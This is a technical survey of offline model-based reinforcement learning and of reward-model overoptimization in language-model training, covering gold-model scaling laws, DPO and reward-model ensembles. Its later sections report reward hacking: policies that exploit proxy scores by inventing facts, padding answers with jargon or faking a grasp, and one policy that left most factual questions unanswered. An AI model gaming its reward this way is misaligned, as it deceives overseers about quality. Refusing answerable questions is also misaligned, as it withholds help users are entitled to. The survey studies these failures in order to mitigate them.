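The sum runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with later ones discounted, and V is the true value under the policy. A prediction error inflates the return only if the predicted state is worth more than the real one. The agent doesn't know V, so it assumes the worst and trains on a penalized reward:

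penalized reward = r − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error at (s, a), and λ converts this error into lost value. If the bound is valid and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return. The policy that maximizes the penalized return should then be about as good as the one that collected the data, or better, because the model is fairly accurate where data are plentiful.

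The λ that guarantees this can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, the expected value can be off by 1. The penalty for this error is 0.99, almost as large as the highest possible reward.

In practice, the agent can't measure the model's error. Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a standard deviation for its own output, and MOPO uses the largest of these as its error estimate, u. This estimate has no theoretical guarantee, so Yu and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by trial, between 0.5 and 5 on the standard tasks. The penalty was essential for the jumping task, where the average return without it was −981. However, MOPO did equally well without it on ordinary HalfCheetah data recorded during an agent's training.

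MOReL instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. If any two of its four networks disagree by more than a threshold, the imagined sequence moves to a state called HALT, where the agent receives a large negative reward at every step. Kidambi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. With γ = 0.99, the factor for this delay is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.05 after 300.

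Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, but a halt does not. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both safeguards in a framework that lets developers combine them.

### Which measure follows the model's errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six ways of measuring u. They first trained models on one dataset and tested them on others for the same robot. For a harder test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overstated most. They then replayed every model-generated step of these policies in the simulator to measure the true error.

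The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the model's error, which is 1 if they rise together perfectly.

| Measure of u | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
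| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble's standard deviation, which combines the noise that each network predicts with the disagreement between the networks' average predictions, did best or tied for best in every column. On HalfCheetah, all the useful measures became less reliable when the agent most needed them, after a policy had exploited the model.

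These measures tracked prediction errors better than they tracked distance from the data. The ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the largest 10% of model errors, and 0.79 for the 10% of imagined steps furthest from any recorded one. This is an advantage for a dynamics model, because the model can be right about unfamiliar actions and the agent should be free to use them. But the largest 1% of errors were hard to isolate. The AUROC for these was 0.93, but the average precision was only 0.25, so most alarms were false at typical thresholds.

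Lu and colleagues also found that errors often spiked during a rollout and then subsided, which suggested using longer rollouts with larger penalties. With 20-step rollouts and a penalty weight adjusted automatically during training, one group of settings averaged a score of 49.0 over 12 datasets, 43% higher than MOPO's average with settings chosen for each dataset. Tuning the measure, the penalty, the number of networks and the rollout length separately for each dataset raised the average to 65.2.

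### Worse results with a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether model errors were the only problem by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The model's error and uncertainty were then zero, so every penalty based on them was zero too.

Returns collapsed on most datasets. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, the score fell from 106.6 with the best earlier penalty method to 17.2 with the true simulator. Scores fell by more than 90% on all three Walker2d datasets. HalfCheetah was less affected, with almost no change on two of its three datasets.

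When Sims and colleagues trained an agent in a learned model without a penalty, its Q-values grew beyond 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The rewards in the model averaged less than 5 and were no higher than the true ones, so the usual explanation, that the agent finds places where the model predicts huge rewards, cannot account for these Q-values.

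### A state that only ever serves as a target

The cause is that rollouts stop early. Suppose that A is the only recorded state in this part of the environment and that rollouts last three steps:

A → B → C → D

Training uses each imagined transition to update the value of its first state, and the target includes the value of its second state. State D appears only as the second state of the last transition, so no update corrects D's value.

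Suppose that nothing in the chain or beyond it earns a reward, so every state is truly worth 0, but the network happens to value D at 10. With γ = 0.99, training produces these values:

| State | Target for its value | Estimate after training | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 × value of B | 9.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 × value of C | 9.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 × value of D | 9.9 | 0 |
| D | None | 10 | 0 |

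More rollouts of the same length only make the values of A, B and C match D's wrong value more closely. A fourth step would supply a target for D, but the state after D would then lack one. Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. If D were also in the dataset, rollouts could start there and correct its value.

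The error can also grow, because raising C's value tends to raise D's, which raises the target for C again. If D's estimate always stays 2% above C's, C's value grows from 10 to 10 billion in about 2,100 rounds of updates. The same loop can make Q-values diverge when an agent learns directly from a dataset, except that there the uncorrected values belong to unfamiliar actions in recorded states.

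Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a simple two-dimensional world. The agent had a perfect model and started each rollout in a central square, but rollouts lasted ten steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved at first, but then it began heading for edge-of-reach states and eventually ignored the reward entirely. When the researchers corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled, the agent learned successfully.

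### Why uncertainty about the environment misses the error

The dynamics model correctly predicts that C leads to D, so no measure of its uncertainty can reveal a problem. But the agent lacks a reliable estimate of D's value, which depends on what happens after D. The model could predict that too, but the rollout ends before it does.

The remedy, RAVL, measures uncertainty in the value network instead. It trains an ensemble of Q-networks (ten for nearly every dataset) and uses their lowest estimate in the target, as SAC-N does. It also adds EDAC's term, which is meant to make the networks' slopes differ. In the two-dimensional world, the networks disagreed much more about edge-of-reach states than about others.

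| Dataset | Penalty, learned model | Penalty, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

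A value ensemble restricts the agent less when the agent trains inside a learned model than when it learns from the dataset alone. The agent's current policy chooses the actions in the model's rollouts, so the Q-networks train on those actions even if they aren't in the dataset. The networks disagree mainly about the states where rollouts end.

Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because models are usually less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The evidence is moderate. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets, so much of the variation in one is unrelated to the other.

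The perfect-model test is also artificial, since a developer with an exact simulator would have no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps. It shows that truncation alone can cause failure, but not how much truncation contributes when the model is wrong. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for these robots are very accurate over short rollouts. In other settings, model error and the truncation problem may occur together. For tasks where the agent receives only images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty for model uncertainty alongside the value ensemble because it improved performance.

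### Hallucinated values

A related error can occur in agents that still interact with the real environment but also learn from imagined transitions. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) proposed that learning suffers when such an agent updates the values of real states toward those of imagined ones. Some imagined states may be impossible to reach, so real experience can never correct their values. They call such values *hallucinated*.

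BorderWorld is a grid with a reward at the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. In the experiment, the agent's model wrongly predicted that it could step into the border, and all values started at 1. The high border values spread to nearby real squares, and the agent kept heading for the border. In Sims and colleagues' perfect-model test, by contrast, the uncorrected states were real and the model's predictions were right.

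Aminmansour and colleagues' remedy runs the model backwards. It predicts which states could have led to a real one and updates their values toward the real state's value. This prevented the error in BorderWorld. The method also did better than forward planning in two standard tasks with learned models, where forward planning did worse than ordinary Q-learning without a model. Those two results are less direct evidence of hallucinated values, because the method also spreads reward information faster.

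### Longer rollouts

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the choice of rollout length as a dilemma. Short rollouts make the agent rely repeatedly on biased value estimates, while long ones accumulate errors from the dynamics model.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, favour long rollouts. Over H steps, the imagined rewards and the final value estimate combine as

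r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ + γᴴ × final value estimate

With γ = 0.99, a final estimate that is 100 too high adds 95 to this total after five steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512. Their method, NEUBAY, routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and does not penalize uncertainty. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. This supports the view that Sims and colleagues' explanation applies to learned models as well as perfect ones.

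NEUBAY's agent also remembers past events and can adapt after training. In a small example with two slot machines, the data covered only one, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty never tried the other machine, even when it was better. NEUBAY's agent tried it briefly and kept playing it if it paid more, losing only a little reward when it paid less.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement between dynamics models, but only to decide where to end a rollout. The value network then estimates what follows. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unfamiliar regions, but assigns a future value of 0 there. This avoids relying on an untrained estimate, but an agent that expects negative rewards elsewhere could learn to seek out those regions.

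## Measuring overoptimization against a gold reward model

Researchers can't check a reward model's scores against true rewards, as they can with Q-values in a simulator. If developers keep optimizing a chatbot against such a model, the score can continue to rise while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is called *overoptimization*. Measuring it requires a second, more trustworthy judge of quality. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers used a larger reward model as that judge, and researchers still use their design.

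### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The training data usually consist of prompts with two answers each, and a label that marks the answer a rater preferred. The reward model is a language model with an extra output that gives one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The *Bradley–Terry model* converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

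If A scores 2 points more than B, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats the other answer)

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other answer, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred answer 2 points below. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

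Only differences between scores affect the reward model's loss, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model provides no measure of uncertainty. The labels also don't record whether a preference was narrow or overwhelming.

### Two ways to optimize against the score

In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes its weights so that it produces high-scoring answers directly.

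Both methods move the policy π away from the initial policy π₀. The usual measure of this movement is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = average of ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), over answers drawn from π

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0 if the two are identical. If the new policy gives only half of the old answers, each twice as often, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

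For best-of-n, the KL follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and ln u averages −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-1,000 has a KL of about 5.9 nats (6.908 − 0.999), and best-of-10 has a KL of about 1.4 nats. This calculation assumes that no two answers tie. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a KL of 0 no matter how many times it is sampled. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound.

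In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away:

objective = average score − λ × KL

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) × exp(score/λ). If one answer scores two points higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is 7.4 times what it was under π₀ when λ = 1, and 55 times when λ = 0.5. Like the restrictions in offline Q-learning, the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the learned scores are reliable, but it depends only on distance from the initial policy, not on how wrong the scores are.

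### A large model in place of human judges

Tracking true quality throughout training would take very many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a *gold model* and defined true quality as its score. The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system.

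The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. The optimization did not use the gold scores.

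On average, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). With best-of-100, it was a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34).

### The two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score if d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

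| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where all gains are lost | α / β | exp(α/β) |

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats, or roughly 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples the score has dropped only to 1.16, so a developer who takes somewhat too many samples loses little. In reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends more strongly on the quality of the proxy. If α/β rises from 4 to 5, the value of d at the peak increases by 25% for best-of-n, but by a factor of 2.7 for reinforcement learning.

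The researchers chose the formulas because they fit the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples, and it also fit when they later tested it on up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it isn't merely a flexible curve. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Random noise in the proxy does not by itself explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around 0. An answer with proxy score s then has an expected gold score of

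s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 means an expected gold score of 2. This is the optimizer's curse, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

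### Proxy size, data, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies allowed more optimization and reached higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β fell as the proxy grew, so the improvement came from the gold score declining later and more slowly.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once reduced the loss on held-out data only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

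Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

The KL penalty also did not raise the gold score at a given KL, although it did raise the proxy score. It made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping training early would. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

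KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same gain, perhaps because many changes to a policy have no effect on quality. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model also makes mistakes. With best-of-30,000, the answer to the riddle with the highest proxy score was a definition of a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge answer. Because the experiment measures quality by the gold model's score, this counts as an improvement.

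Gold and proxy models are also similar networks, so they may share errors that a person would notice. Optimization could then exploit a shared error without creating a gap between the two scores. Heavily optimized answers are unlike either model's training data, so the gold scores are least reliable where optimization has gone furthest.

A gold model that imitated raters perfectly would still miss the difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those judgements would reward the same trick. Gao and colleagues' curves therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, whereas real overoptimization also includes any errors in the labels. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated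 Ratings* (2026) instead tries to predict how much people's own ratings improve when a proxy is optimized.

### How much data supports how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used up to 8,192 samples per prompt to find the highest gold score each proxy could reach.

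This peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% using ln M and 80.3% using √M. The first two are so close that the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but both imply very slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by only 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

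The researchers explain the slow growth with a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. No policy trained on them can do better on average than the best of those 2M answers, whose expected quality grows with √(ln M). A policy with a KL budget of K can improve by at most an amount proportional to √K. The smaller limit applies, so the KL budget should grow with ln M, and increasing it faster risks overoptimization.

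Real answers aren't independent, and a network can generalize from a comparison. The experiments also used best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, which only reweighted sampled answers, so they don't test what happens when training changes the policy.

### Gains that the gold score does not confirm

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did run reinforcement learning, on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They averaged two gold models of about 8 billion parameters and put all scores on a common scale. They then measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match:

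unmatched share = 1 − gold gain / proxy gain

After 600 training steps, this share was 41% or 43% for the Qwen policies, depending on the proxy, and 61% or 66% for the Llama policies. The gold score mostly levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a penalty one fifth as strong, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in two runs with stronger penalties. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping, since a policy that stops changing can't go far past the peak.

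Better proxies reduced the unmatched share. With best-of-64, it was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

Two proxies with the same accuracy led to opposite faults. One was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. They learned from the same pool of comparisons, and both agreed with the gold labels on 79.8% of held-out pairs, a measure that revealed neither fault. The researchers asked the trained policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Policies optimized against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% and 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Against the Llama proxy, the rates fell to 17% and 30%, but these policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

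Judges from another model family agreed with the gold score on about 86% of test pairs. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91%, so they may share some errors.

Scoring some answers with the gold models during training helped. For these answers, the gold models' score replaced the proxy's, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by a large margin. Without gold scoring, outside judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones 66.6% of the time. This rose to 71.4% when 20% of answers received gold scores, but only to 67.2% when 2% did and the penalty was ten times as large.

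Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through training and retrain the proxy. If the same constants apply in each of k rounds and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd × ln k, so the second round adds 0.69βd and the eleventh only 0.10βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which retraining slowed overoptimization, with diminishing gains. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that predicted only numerical scores was overoptimized within 200 training steps in every round, even though each update had restored its agreement with the expert model it imitated.

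The gold score need not rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have declined from early in training. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

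### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons directly. It reverses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives the score that a policy implies:

implied score = λ × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + a constant for the prompt

DPO substitutes this implied score into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels, and trains π to minimize the loss. There is no separate reward model for π to exploit, but overoptimization may still be possible.

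Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO also overoptimizes. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using DPO and two variants with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and with weak penalties it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. One variant, IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two implied scores, was less affected.

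A likely reason is that the loss constrains only the answers in the data. Suppose the initial policy gives the preferred and the rejected answer a probability of 10% each, and training lowers these to 5% and 1%. The loss improves because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14% of the probability has moved to answers that no rater compared. Some of this movement is harmless or even necessary. Rafailov and colleagues found that performance first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, then declined.

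For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied scores was strongly related to the win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add that the loss on held-out comparisons does not reliably indicate when to stop training. They attribute over-optimization to a lack of pessimism, since DPO in effect treats its implied scores as exact. Their cautious variant, which favours answers to which several separately trained policies all assign high probability, outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

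### Why the size of rare errors matters

Even a strict limit on KL may fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the initial policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

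Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely gives an answer with a gigantic score. Suppose it gives answers that score above t with probability 100/t. This raises the average score by about 100 or more. The KL cost depends on how rare such answers were under the initial policy:

| Score threshold t | Share of answers changed | KL if the initial probability is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL if it is exp(−t) (light tail) |
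|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | about 100 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can reach the same average score with less KL divergence by giving more extreme answers. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If quality and error are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

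The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. The researchers consider it more likely that the KL would grow along with the score. A reward model with a maximum score also rules out the extreme case. The good result for light tails may also not hold in practice, because errors probably depend on the quality of the answer.

To see which case applies, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one result for random strings of text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with high scores. Outputting the best one 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The models had only 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and a sample can easily miss rare errors.

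Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in an answer's probability. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 9.2 at both thresholds, so moving to more extreme answers no longer reduces the divergence. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, a Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did.

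The effect of best-of-n depends similarly on the tail of the error distribution. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that when true quality has a maximum and the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, quality keeps rising with n if the errors are normally distributed, plateaus if they have an exponential tail, and eventually returns to that of a random answer if they are heavy-tailed. Normal errors can also reduce quality if they vary most for bad answers. In one simulation where quality declined, the proxy still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

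They also tested learned reward models on tasks where a program can check the answer, which avoids the need for a gold model. In 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. On two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem, none of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given both question and answer. One did when given only the answers to the harder set. Its accuracy peaked with four samples and was 6 percentage points lower with 256.

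These results don't extend to larger n. If a reward model's scores are wrong only in the top 0.1%, best-of-32 selects a wrongly scored answer about 3% of the time, while best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

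## Ensembles of reward models that share the same errors

A high score from a reward model doesn't show whether the score is wrong. When reward models trained on the same comparisons give an answer different scores, developers can lower its overall score, much as SAC-N and MSG do with Q-values. Such ensembles have reduced overoptimization in most experiments. But they can't correct an error that all their members make, and reward models that start from the same language model tend to make similar errors.

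### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores that several reward models give an answer:

- The *mean* is the average score.
- The *minimum* is the lowest score, so a single low score is enough to hold the result down.
- The *variance penalty* gives the mean minus w × variance, where w sets the strength of the penalty.

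Suppose three reward models score two answers. One answer gets 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9, and the other gets 5, 3 and 1.

| Rule | Scores 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | Scores 5, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Variance penalty, w = 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The two answers tie under the mean, but the two cautious rules rank the answer with similar scores higher. That is the right choice if one model wrongly gave the other answer a 5. But suppose the answer with similar scores contains an invented citation and is worth −2, and none of the models has learned to detect invented citations. Its combined score stays near 3 under every rule, so the cautious rules still rank it above an answer that may be good.

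The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so each model can shift all its scores for a prompt by a constant without changing the loss. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score. To prevent this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero.

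### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who lowers the average by shifting weight toward the members with low scores, but pays a cost for departing from equal weights. The cost is λ times the KL divergence from equal weights, where λ is also the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The lowest total the opponent can reach, counting the cost, is

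combined score = −λ × ln(average of exp(−score/λ))

For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with λ = 1, the opponent puts 87% of the weight on the score of 1. The weighted average is 1.30 and the opponent's penalty is 0.66, so the combined score is 1.96. The combined score approaches the mean as λ grows and the minimum as λ shrinks toward 0. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance penalty with w = 1/(2λ).

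| λ | Formula for scores 5, 3, 1 | Variance penalty, w = 1/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −10.33 |

At small λ, the variance penalty falls below the lowest score that any member gave, which no weighting of the members could justify.

The derivation shows what each rule assumes. The mean ignores uncertainty, which is reasonable if a strong KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The minimum suits a reward model that could be arbitrarily wrong. The variance penalty assumes roughly normal uncertainty, and with five ensemble members the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the opponent and the policy for simplicity, though the two could differ. Their paper contains no experiments.

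The derivation also assumes that the spread of the members' scores reflects how wrong those scores might be. The combined score is never below the lowest member's score, so it is too high whenever every member overrates an answer.

### How closely disagreement follows error

An early test of this assumption was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles of reward models to judge summaries. Every member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer. In most of their tests, each member also trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

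To measure errors exactly, they first trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human comparisons, then generated the ensemble's training labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's preference probabilities and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities.

The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The models' probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated against human labels. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore match its overall error rate even when its disagreement poorly identifies which predictions are wrong.

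Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. The algorithm picked 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, each time taking the most informative of 16 random candidates. Reward models trained on these comparisons were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen ones. A similar method had often helped in simulated robotics and Atari games, where the networks had no pretraining.

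They suspect the shared pretrained model is the cause. Fine-tuning changes it only slightly, so the ensemble members stay alike, much as Q-networks do when they train toward a shared target. They suggest pretraining several language models separately. Their tests covered only summaries from existing datasets, not answers that a policy had optimized to score highly.

### Large gains against a gold model

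Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles lead to better answers. They used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, which consisted of 46,000 comparisons in the main experiments. The five differed only in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

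With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) did better than a single proxy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell late in optimization under the mean, but not under the other two rules.

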